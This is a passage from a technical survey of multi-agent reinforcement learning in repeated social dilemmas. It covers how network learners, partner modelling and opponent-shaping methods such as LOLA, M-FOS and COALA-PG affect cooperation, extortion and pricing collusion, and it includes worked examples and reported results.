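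Recurrent memory did not produce cooperation by itself either. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks that read the whole history of a 100-round game. One version, with γ = 0.99, was an actor-critic learner, which adjusts its action probabilities directly using a value estimate. Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. Agents learned to cooperate when half their games were against fixed partners with random memory-one strategies, which made it useful to infer what kind of partner they faced.

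### Cooperation as a course of action

In many situations, cooperation takes a series of actions instead of one choice. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied pairs of independent DQNs in two such games, each with episodes of 1,000 steps. In Gathering, players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other player for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close by when it is caught. The paper treated frequent use of the beam in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack as defection.

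Scarce apples made the Gathering players more aggressive, and a larger team bonus made the wolves hunt together more. Leibo and colleagues then varied the learners themselves:

| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher γ | More defection | More defection |
| More stored experience | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |

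The effect of γ is the reverse of what one would expect from the repeated donation game. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Gathering, firing the beam brings no immediate reward and helps only later, when the player can collect apples without competition. A patient learner gives more weight to that later reward, so it is more aggressive. The effect of network size depends on which behaviour is harder to learn. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone.

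In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) gave each of 900 agents on a grid two Q-networks, one for choosing whether to cooperate and one for choosing which of its four neighbours to play with. Two neighbours played only if both agreed. An agent received 1 for mutual cooperation, b for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. With the last four rounds as input, 98.7% of agents cooperated at b = 1.20, but only 29.4% did at b = 1.26.

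Agents that used only the current round did much worse, with cooperation at 64% for b = 1.20 and 19% for b = 1.22. The experiment cannot separate the effect of longer memory from that of the changed reward, because the setting that lengthened the memory also averaged payoffs from earlier rounds into the reward. That average credits an agent's current action with some of its past payoffs. The reward also included a comparison with what the other action was earning across the population.

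### Pricing with networks

Economists have tested whether replacing the table helps pricing algorithms keep prices high. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) compared tabular Q-learning with DQN and PPO in several simulated markets with two sellers. Tabular Q-learning produced more collusion, while DQN and PPO generally settled closer to the competitive price.

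Frick found collusion between sellers using soft actor-critic, which trains one network to estimate values and another to set prices. In a standard version of this market, a table has 3,375 entries and takes about a million periods to settle. Frick's algorithms needed about 50,000 periods. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the monopoly profit, they averaged about 0.3, less than the 0.4 that uniform pricing would have scored, so Frick also tested whether the sellers punished undercutting. In 36% of the tests, a seller that undercut its rival for one period lost by doing so. In most of the others, it gained at most 1%.

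The two studies report different results for PPO. In Frick's market, PPO reached more than 80% of the possible profit gain within about 5,000 periods, but it did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did, which left it open to exploitation. Deng and colleagues found that PPO set prices close to the competitive level. The details of training appear to matter at least as much as the choice between a table and a network.

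### What a network does not change

A standard DQN uses the same one-step target as tabular Q-learning, including at the end of an episode. An action therefore still gets no credit for a payoff in a later episode, regardless of how much memory the network has.

Target networks, a common stabilizing technique, even slow the spread of value to earlier rounds. DQNs usually compute their targets from a frozen copy of the network, which they refresh at intervals. Without generalization between rounds, value moves back one round per refresh, so in the eleven-round example with a repayment in round 10, it takes ten refreshes to reach the cooperative act. With a refresh every 10,000 steps, as in Harb and Precup's experiments, that takes 100,000 steps.

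The discount factor still limits how long a payoff is worth waiting for, and it becomes harder to interpret. One strategy can be best in every state with a full table, but when states share weights, improving the choice in one state may worsen it in another, and the discounted sum does not determine how to trade off the two. Frick notes that maximizing discounted profit is then not a well-defined problem, and therefore has the algorithms maximize average profit instead.

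The partner's behaviour also keeps changing, and stored experience can make it harder to adapt. A DQN learns from random samples of past transitions, which it stores in a replay buffer. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, the default buffer held 100,000 transitions, or 100 episodes. If a partner began to reciprocate ten episodes ago, 90% of that buffer describes its old behaviour. Son and colleagues emptied the buffer after every update for this reason. But a buffer ten times larger reduced defection in both of Leibo and colleagues' games, so the benefit of more experience can outweigh the harm from outdated data.

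### When estimates feed on themselves

Bootstrapping is slow but stable with a table and a fixed partner. It can become unstable when the learner also uses shared weights and off-policy data, which comes from behaviour other than the strategy it is evaluating. Researchers call the combination of all three the deadly triad.

Suppose a partner never returns favours, and leave out the cost of giving to keep the arithmetic simple. The correct value of every state is then 0. The learner has one weight, w, and values a state at w with one favour outstanding and at 2w with two. If it updates only on moves from one favour to two, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update gives

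w ← w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w.

After 100 updates the estimate is about 2,200 times its starting value, even though the learner has received no reward. Favours seem more and more valuable if w starts above zero, and more and more harmful if it starts below zero.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth. A table would store the two values separately, so raising one would not raise the other. A Monte Carlo target would be the actual return, which is 0. If the learner also updated on what happens after the second favour, where the target is 0, each of those updates would multiply w by 0.6, and one for every six of the original updates would be enough to make w shrink. Q-learning does not guarantee such a mix, because it learns about the actions it rates highest from whatever data exploration and the replay buffer supply.

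In this example the estimate grows only if γ is above 0.5, so the high discount factors that late payoffs require make the problem worse. A target network slows the growth but doesn't stop it, since w still rises by a factor of up to 1.8 at each refresh.

Training runs often fail less dramatically, and for several reasons at once. Frick cites evidence that in around two-thirds of trials on continuous-control tasks, the agent fails to learn any sensible behaviour. In Tennis, Harb and Precup's recurrent network without traces learned to win but twice went back to endless rallies. Weis and colleagues paired actor-critic agents that had first learned to exploit others. The pairs began to cooperate, but in some runs they later went back to defecting.

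Successful cooperation can also weaken the learned punishments that sustain it. Frick's algorithms tended to keep their punishments until the replay buffer had filled with identical experiences. While nobody defects, a table's entries for punishment stay the same, but a network's estimates can change because training keeps adjusting the weights they share with other estimates.

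## Modelling the partner and shaping what it learns

A Q-learner, whether it uses a table or a network, has to wait for a partner to reciprocate a gift before it can learn the value of giving. If the learner has an accurate model of how its partner responds to each recent history, it can calculate that value instead.

### Planning against a partner's responses

The simplest partner model counts how often the partner cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Because the learner already knows its own payoffs, it can use these counts to predict the reward and next state to expect from any action. It can then compute the usual target for every state and action without playing, repeating these passes through the table, called sweeps, until the values settle.

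Against a tit-for-tat partner, only the learner's own last move matters, so the four states reduce to two. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the sweeps give these values:

| Learner's last move | Next move | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 4 | 8.5 | 11.65 | 40 |
| C | D | 5 | 5 | 8.15 | 36.5 |
| D | C | −1 | 3.5 | 6.65 | 35 |
| D | D | 0 | 0 | 3.15 | 31.5 |

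From the second sweep on, the value of cooperating is 3.5 higher than that of defecting in both states, which is the correct difference. A one-step Q-learner with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 needs about 200 rounds to reach the same result. The planner needs only enough rounds to estimate the partner's responses.

That can take few rounds. Let p be the estimated probability that the partner cooperates after the learner cooperates, and q the probability that it cooperates after the learner defects. Cooperating is better if γb(p − q) > c, which here means p must exceed q by more than 0.22. Suppose the learner knows that q is close to zero and starts p at 1/2, as if it had already seen one gift returned and one not. It will try cooperating. A tit-for-tat partner returns the first gift, which raises p to 2/3. A partner who always defects lowers p to 1/3, 1/4 and then 1/5, so the learner stops after three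 gifts.

Planning also works with long delays if the model records the right events. For the partner who copies the learner's move from ten rounds earlier, the planner needs 1,024 states and eleven sweeps to find that cooperating is worth 0.74 more than defecting. But a learner that doesn't know which move the partner copies could have to estimate the partner's response to each of about a million ten-round histories. It could instead test each of its last ten moves separately, which takes only ten comparisons but assumes that the partner responds to just one of those moves.

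If the partner's memory is limited and its strategy is fixed, the learner needs no more memory than the partner has. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that some best reply depends only on the history the partner uses. For memory-one partners, *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) gives a formula for a memory-one strategy's payoff and a method for finding the best memory-one reply.

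### Partners that learn

A model of this kind describes what the partner does now. If the partner is a Q-learner whose table prescribes defection in every state, the model correctly predicts defection, and the learner plans to defect as well. To assign any value to cooperating, the learner has to predict how its own moves will change the partner's table.

Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, make the partner's Q-table part of the planner's state. They assume the planner knows the partner's learning algorithm and can therefore work out how each round's outcome changes the partner's estimates. Because the estimates can take any value, the planner rounds them to a limited number of levels. A partner with no memory has two entries in its table, which gives 100 states at ten levels per entry. A partner that remembers one round has eight entries, which gives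 100 million states at the same ten levels.

Planning further ahead also requires patience. Suppose the learner plays tit-for-tat to teach a defecting Q-learner that gifts are returned. The partner explores cooperation about once in twenty rounds, and each time the teacher gives up 1 unit of payoff to return the gift. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the partner needs nine returned gifts, over about 180 rounds, before it prefers to cooperate after mutual defection. Even if full cooperation followed immediately, raising the teacher's payoff by about 3.75 per round, teaching would be worthwhile only if the teacher's own γ were above roughly 0.975.

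### Differentiating through the partner's next update

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, which includes the partner's next learning step in the learner's own update. Choosing actions for their effect on what the partner will learn is called opponent shaping, even when the aim is cooperation.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' strategies, such as their probabilities of cooperating after each outcome, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected discounted returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), with θ₂ held fixed. LOLA instead aims to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where the partner's expected step is

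Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η is the size of the partner's step. For a small step,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the direction in which LOLA changes its strategy:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive learner's gradient. The added term multiplies two effects: how much a change in the partner's strategy would help the learner, and how much the learner's strategy influences that change. (Foerster and colleagues ignore the effect of θ₁ on ∇₂V₁ itself.)

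A small version of the donation game shows what the added term does. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability y in every round. The learner returns a gift in the next round with probability x and otherwise defects. With b = 5 and c = 1, the average payoffs per round are

V₁ = 5y − xy and V₂ = 5xy − y.

A naive learner sees that returning gifts costs it something, since the slope of V₁ with respect to x is −y, so it lowers x. The partner's slope with respect to y is 5x − 1, so the partner learns to cooperate more if the learner returns over a fifth of its gifts. LOLA's slope for x combines the two:

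−y + 5η(5 − x).

If x and y are both 0.1 and η = 0.1, the slope is −0.1 + 2.45 = 2.35. LOLA therefore returns more gifts, even though each one lowers its current payoff.

If the partner learns more slowly, with η = 0.01, the same formula gives a slope that turns negative once the partner cooperates in about a quarter of rounds. LOLA then starts to return fewer gifts, because it accounts for only the partner's next small learning step and not the steps that would follow.

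Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of learners in 50 runs at γ = 0.96. Their game is the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and 2 subtracted from every payoff, so mutual cooperation is worth −1 and mutual defection −2.

| Pair | Probability of playing tit-for-tat | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, gradients estimated from play | 20.0% | −1.98 |
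| LOLA, gradients estimated from play | 66.4% | −1.17 |

Neither win-stay lose-shift nor tit-for-tat is stable among ordinary Q-learners when a gift is worth only twice as much to the receiver as what the giver gives up. LOLA can sustain tit-for-tat because it also takes into account what its partner would learn if LOLA stopped retaliating.

LOLA requires the partner's strategy parameters, payoffs, learning rule and step size. Foerster and colleagues reply that a learner can estimate the strategy parameters by finding the values that make the partner's observed moves most likely. They tested this in the Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins, and a player loses points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. LOLA players picked up their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters and about 60% when they estimated them. Naive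 learners took coins of either colour. Estimating the parameters therefore recovers only part of the benefit, and it does not reveal the partner's payoffs or learning rule.

An ε-greedy Q-learner is hard for LOLA to model because a small change in the learner's table usually leaves its behaviour unchanged but occasionally reverses a choice, and a gradient cannot predict that jump. LOLA still had the highest average payoff in a prisoner's dilemma tournament that included Q-learners, so the update it assumes apparently doesn't have to match the partner's exactly.

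### When two shapers meet

LOLA assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each player expects to shape the other without adapting in turn. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same expectation that the partner will comply.

This can lead to large losses in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that LOLA averaged 0.94 against naive learners, but the same behaviour left two LOLA players averaging −85.96, which means they crashed in most rounds.

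Later methods are meant to remove the inconsistency. *LOQA* (2024) describes stable opponent shaping as a blend of LOLA and a more cautious rule that has convergence guarantees. COLA trains a neural network to find mutually consistent update rules for both players. These methods still require information about the partner's payoffs and learning.

A player could also try to exploit a LOLA player by predicting its LOLA update. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the prisoner's dilemma and found no gain. The player making the prediction averaged −1.17 and its LOLA opponent −1.14, while two LOLA players averaged −1.04 each. They warned, however, that a broader search for strategies might succeed where gradients had failed. Lu and colleagues later used a genetic algorithm, which selects among many random variations, to find a strategy that earned −0.73 while holding LOLA to −2.09. When they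 used the gradient-based method PPO instead, both players averaged about −1.

### Treating many episodes as one

The most direct way to capture payoffs in later episodes is to make the whole series the unit of learning. Lu and colleagues' model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) does this with a second game, the meta-game, in which each step is one complete episode:

1. The state consists of both players' strategies in the last episode.
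2. The learner's action is to choose its strategy for the next episode.
3. The reward is the learner's total payoff in that episode.
4. The partner then updates its strategy by its own learning rule, which produces the next state.

The learner maximizes the sum of these rewards over the series. If it cooperates in one episode and the partner learns to reciprocate five episodes later, that sum includes both the early loss and the later gain. M-FOS does not need a formula for the partner's update, since it observes the result.

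The meta-game also applies the discount factor per episode instead of per round. Lu and colleagues set it to 0.99 when they trained with PPO, so a payoff ten episodes later has a weight of 0.90. Discounting at the same rate per round would give that payoff almost no weight.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each series lasted 100 episodes, and the players used the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments:

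| Learner | Partner | Learner's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the partner became cooperative. It then alternated between defecting and giving the partner just enough reason to keep cooperating. The naive learner did worse than under mutual defection because each update moved it only part of the way towards its best reply, and M-FOS changed strategy again before it got there.

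Two M-FOS players reached mutual cooperation, mostly through tit-for-tat, but only when Lu and colleagues started their training against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS players.

The method needs many episodes because each step of learning about the partner takes an entire one. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) studies a version that uses a table for the meta-game, and finds that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the underlying game. Even the memory-one prisoner's dilemma requires a large table. If each player's strategy consists of five probabilities, including one for the opening move, and the table distinguishes ten levels of each, there are ten billion states and 100,000 actions in each state.

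### Giving an action credit for the partner's learning

Lu and colleagues calculated exact payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. In practice, a partner usually learns from a batch of noisy games, so one cooperative act has only a small effect on what the partner learns. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, work out how much credit such an act should receive.

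Suppose the partner plays B games in parallel and updates its strategy once from all of them. The learner's act in one game changes that update by roughly 1/B, but the updated partner then plays in all B games. The correct credit for the act is therefore

(1/B) × [later rewards in this episode of this game + rewards in all later episodes, summed over the B games].

The learner adds up the resulting gradients over all games instead of averaging them. Meulemans and colleagues call this policy-gradient rule COALA-PG.

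For example, let B = 100, and suppose one gift lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and leads the partner to give an extra 0.05 in each of the 100 games after the partner's update. The bracket is −1 + 100 × 0.05 = 4, so the gift should get positive credit. A learner that counted only the game in which it gave the gift would calculate −1 + 0.05 = −0.95 and learn to stop giving.

Meulemans and colleagues trained recurrent networks that remember play across episodes, in groups of both naive and learning-aware players. With COALA-PG, the learning-aware players cooperated with one another and exploited the naive ones. With the M-FOS rule and the same network, the whole group ended up defecting. M-FOS gave too much weight to the current episode's rewards, an error that did not matter in the earlier tests with exact payoffs.

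They also tested a game in which two players pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Learning-aware players trained with COALA-PG earned more than those trained with the M-FOS rule, shared the cleaning more equally, and less often used a beam that temporarily freezes the other player.

### From extortion to cooperation

These results raise the objection that shaping seems to produce exploitation at least as readily as cooperation. Exploitation is also the more profitable way to shape a naive learner. In the small donation game above, a shaping learner that returns 30% of gifts still gives its partner a reason to cooperate, because each gift costs the partner 1 and brings back 1.5 on average. If the partner then always cooperates, the shaping learner gets 4.7 per round and the partner 0.5, instead of 4 each. Such strategies, known as extortion, make cooperation the partner's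 best reply but keep most of the benefit for the player using them.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that extortion can nevertheless lead to cooperation when both players attempt it. At γ = 0.9, a player facing someone who returns 30% of gifts loses 1 by giving and gains 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.35 on average, so it does better by returning every gift. If both players extort, each therefore has a reason to become more cooperative. In their simulations, strategies developed to extort naive learners became cooperative when two learning-aware players faced each other.

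Whether players learn to cooperate depends on the mix of partners they meet. Players that met both naive and learning-aware partners learned to cooperate even when they began by always defecting. Players that met only learning-aware partners remained in mutual defection because they never observed how a partner's strategy changes in response to theirs. This also explains why M-FOS players needed to start with naive partners.

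LOLA combines both pressures in a different way. When two LOLA players meet, each models the other as a naive learner that starts from the other's current strategy. If they look only a few updates ahead, this model still resembles the real partner, and the pair learns to cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA look many updates ahead, it exploited naive learners better, but two LOLA players tried to extort each other and both earned little.

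Weis and colleagues showed in February 2026 that neither a separate meta-game nor a designated naive learner is necessary. The mixed training that led their recurrent networks to cooperate also taught them to adapt to a partner within a game while their weights stayed fixed (in-context learning). A partner can shape such a player within that game, so a payoff that would otherwise come many episodes later comes in the same episode.

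To test this explanation, they first trained a network only against random memory-one strategies, and it learned to find a good reply to each during the game. They then froze it and trained a second network against it, and the second network learned extortion. Two networks that had learned extortion became more cooperative when they trained against each other, both within games and from one game to the next.

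When Weis and colleagues gave the networks their partner's identity at the start of each game, cooperation collapsed despite the mixed training. A network with this information does not need to adapt during play, so its partner can no longer influence it through that adaptation.

One of their two learning methods also plans with a model of the partner. The network learns to predict the whole sequence of moves and rewards, then simulates how the game would continue after each possible action. It favours actions with higher simulated returns and retrains on the games that follow. Their other method, an actor-critic learner, cooperated without explicit planning.

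### Shaping between language models

Language models can shape one another too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, with PPO. In each trial, the models played five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The naive model saw the previous round, and it updated its weights after each episode. The shaper also saw a running count of each outcome, and it updated its weights only at the end of the trial, to maximize its total payoff.

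In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive models ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 per round each. The shaper earned 3.96 and its partner only 0.10, averaged over five runs. The result hardly changed whether the partner initially cooperated 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Giving a naive model a summary of the current episode did not produce the same effect, so extra information alone does not explain the shaper's advantage.

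The shaper made the pair cooperate only when Garcia Segura and colleagues changed its payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The partner kept its original payoffs and earned 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs did not work, because at equilibrium the shaper then cooperated while its partner defected.

Shaping was more benign in the stag hunt, where neither player gains by exploiting the other's cooperation. Without a shaper, 90% of runs settled on the poorer equilibrium and the average payoff was 1.30, whereas with a shaper both players earned 3.96. The experiments tested only a small model that answers with a single word or letter, so they do not show what larger models could do through conversation.

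### Shaping with less information

Two methods from late 2026 try to influence a learning partner without access to its parameters or payoffs. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, start with a Q-function that depends on both players' actions. A neural network predicts how the partner will respond to each of the learner's actions. The learner then adds a term that values the situation as if the players had swapped places:

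Q_coop(s, a, a′) = Q(s, a, a′) + κ Q(s, â′, a).

Here a is the learner's action, a′ is the partner's actual action, â′ is the partner's predicted action, and κ sets the weight of the partner's perspective. If only the next payoff counts, cooperating in the donation game lowers the learner's payoff by c and raises the added term by κb. The learner therefore cooperates whenever κ exceeds c/b, which is 0.2 here, even against a partner who always defects.

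Morri and colleagues confirmed that this cooperative version is easy to exploit. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, it scored 0.7 per round against a PPO learner, which scored 3.7. They therefore trained a second, hostile version by subtracting the added term, and let the learner switch between the two. The learner adds up how far the partner's moves fall short of those expected from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the learner defects for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperates again.

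Against the switching learner, PPO learned to cooperate, and the players' combined payoff reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO learners. This worked even when both players were learning from scratch. The method resembles tit-for-tat with a delay. The partner learns to cooperate because defection is made unprofitable, and the method does not predict the partner's updates. In the apple-picking game, the purely cooperative version had the higher average combined payoff (18 against 16), though results varied widely between runs. Punishment seems less useful where the main difficulty is dividing the work.

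*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a computer to discover the learning rule. Its method, DUOS, trains a network that takes as input the player's own record of a 20-round match, including how often each outcome occurred, how the partner responded and what the player earned. The network then sets how much to raise or lower the player's tendency to cooperate after each outcome. Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximize payoffs over a series of matches against copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies, and later against players trained to exploit it. After training, the rule stays fixed and needs no private information about its partner.

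By the end of 50 matches against a naive learner, the naive player cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When DUOS played its final strategy from the first match on, the naive player cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The naive player had therefore learned to cooperate from DUOS's gradual change of strategy, not from its final strategy. Two copies of DUOS reached 99.8% mutual cooperation in their final rounds, but Lee and colleagues had trained each copy on the average of both payoffs, so this result is weaker evidence that self-interest alone is enough to produce cooperation.

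DUOS had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma tournament although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. Shapers still clashed in Chicken, where DUOS mostly crashed when paired with M-FOS or another shaping method because neither side yielded.

### What a Q-table can use

The methods differ in what they need to know about the partner during play and in whether the learner can keep its Q-table:

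| Method | Information about the partner | Use with a Q-table |
|---|---|---|
| Counting responses and planning | Its moves | Yes |
| Planning over its Q-estimates | Its learning algorithm | Yes, after rounding the estimates |
| LOLA | Its strategy or a fitted model, its payoffs and learning step | No, needs gradients |
| M-FOS | Its strategy, or a record of the last episode | Only in very small games |
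| COALA-PG | Its moves over many episodes | No, needs policy gradients |
| In-context inference | Its moves in the current episode | No, needs a network with memory |
| Reciprocal Q-augmentation | Its moves | Possible, but tested only with an actor-critic |
| DUOS | Its moves | No, adjusts action probabilities |

Papers often describe LOLA's strategies in the prisoner's dilemma as tabular, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) does. That table contains probabilities of cooperating, which gradients can adjust smoothly, rather than the estimates of future reward found in a Q-table.

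A designer could build a small meta-game for a Q-table by treating each 20-round episode as one step and limiting the learner to two strategies, always defect and tit-for-tat. Besides the partner's recent cooperation rate, the state would have to include an estimate of the partner's table, or at least a count of the gifts returned so far. In the teaching example, the partner's table moves towards cooperation for nine episodes while its behaviour stays the same. With the cooperation rate alone, both strategies would lead to the same recorded state during those episodes, and tit-for-tat would appear only to earn less reward.

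Even with that count, the payoff from teaching would have to pass back through about nine entries. At α = 0.1, the first entry would reach half of the payoff's value only after about a hundred successful series. Each series would need a partner that had not yet learned to cooperate. An ε-greedy learner would also struggle to complete the first series, because every episode of tit-for-tat lowers the learner's payoff until the partner responds. A designer who knows that tit-for-tat teaches reciprocity can avoid this search by programming one player to use it from the start.
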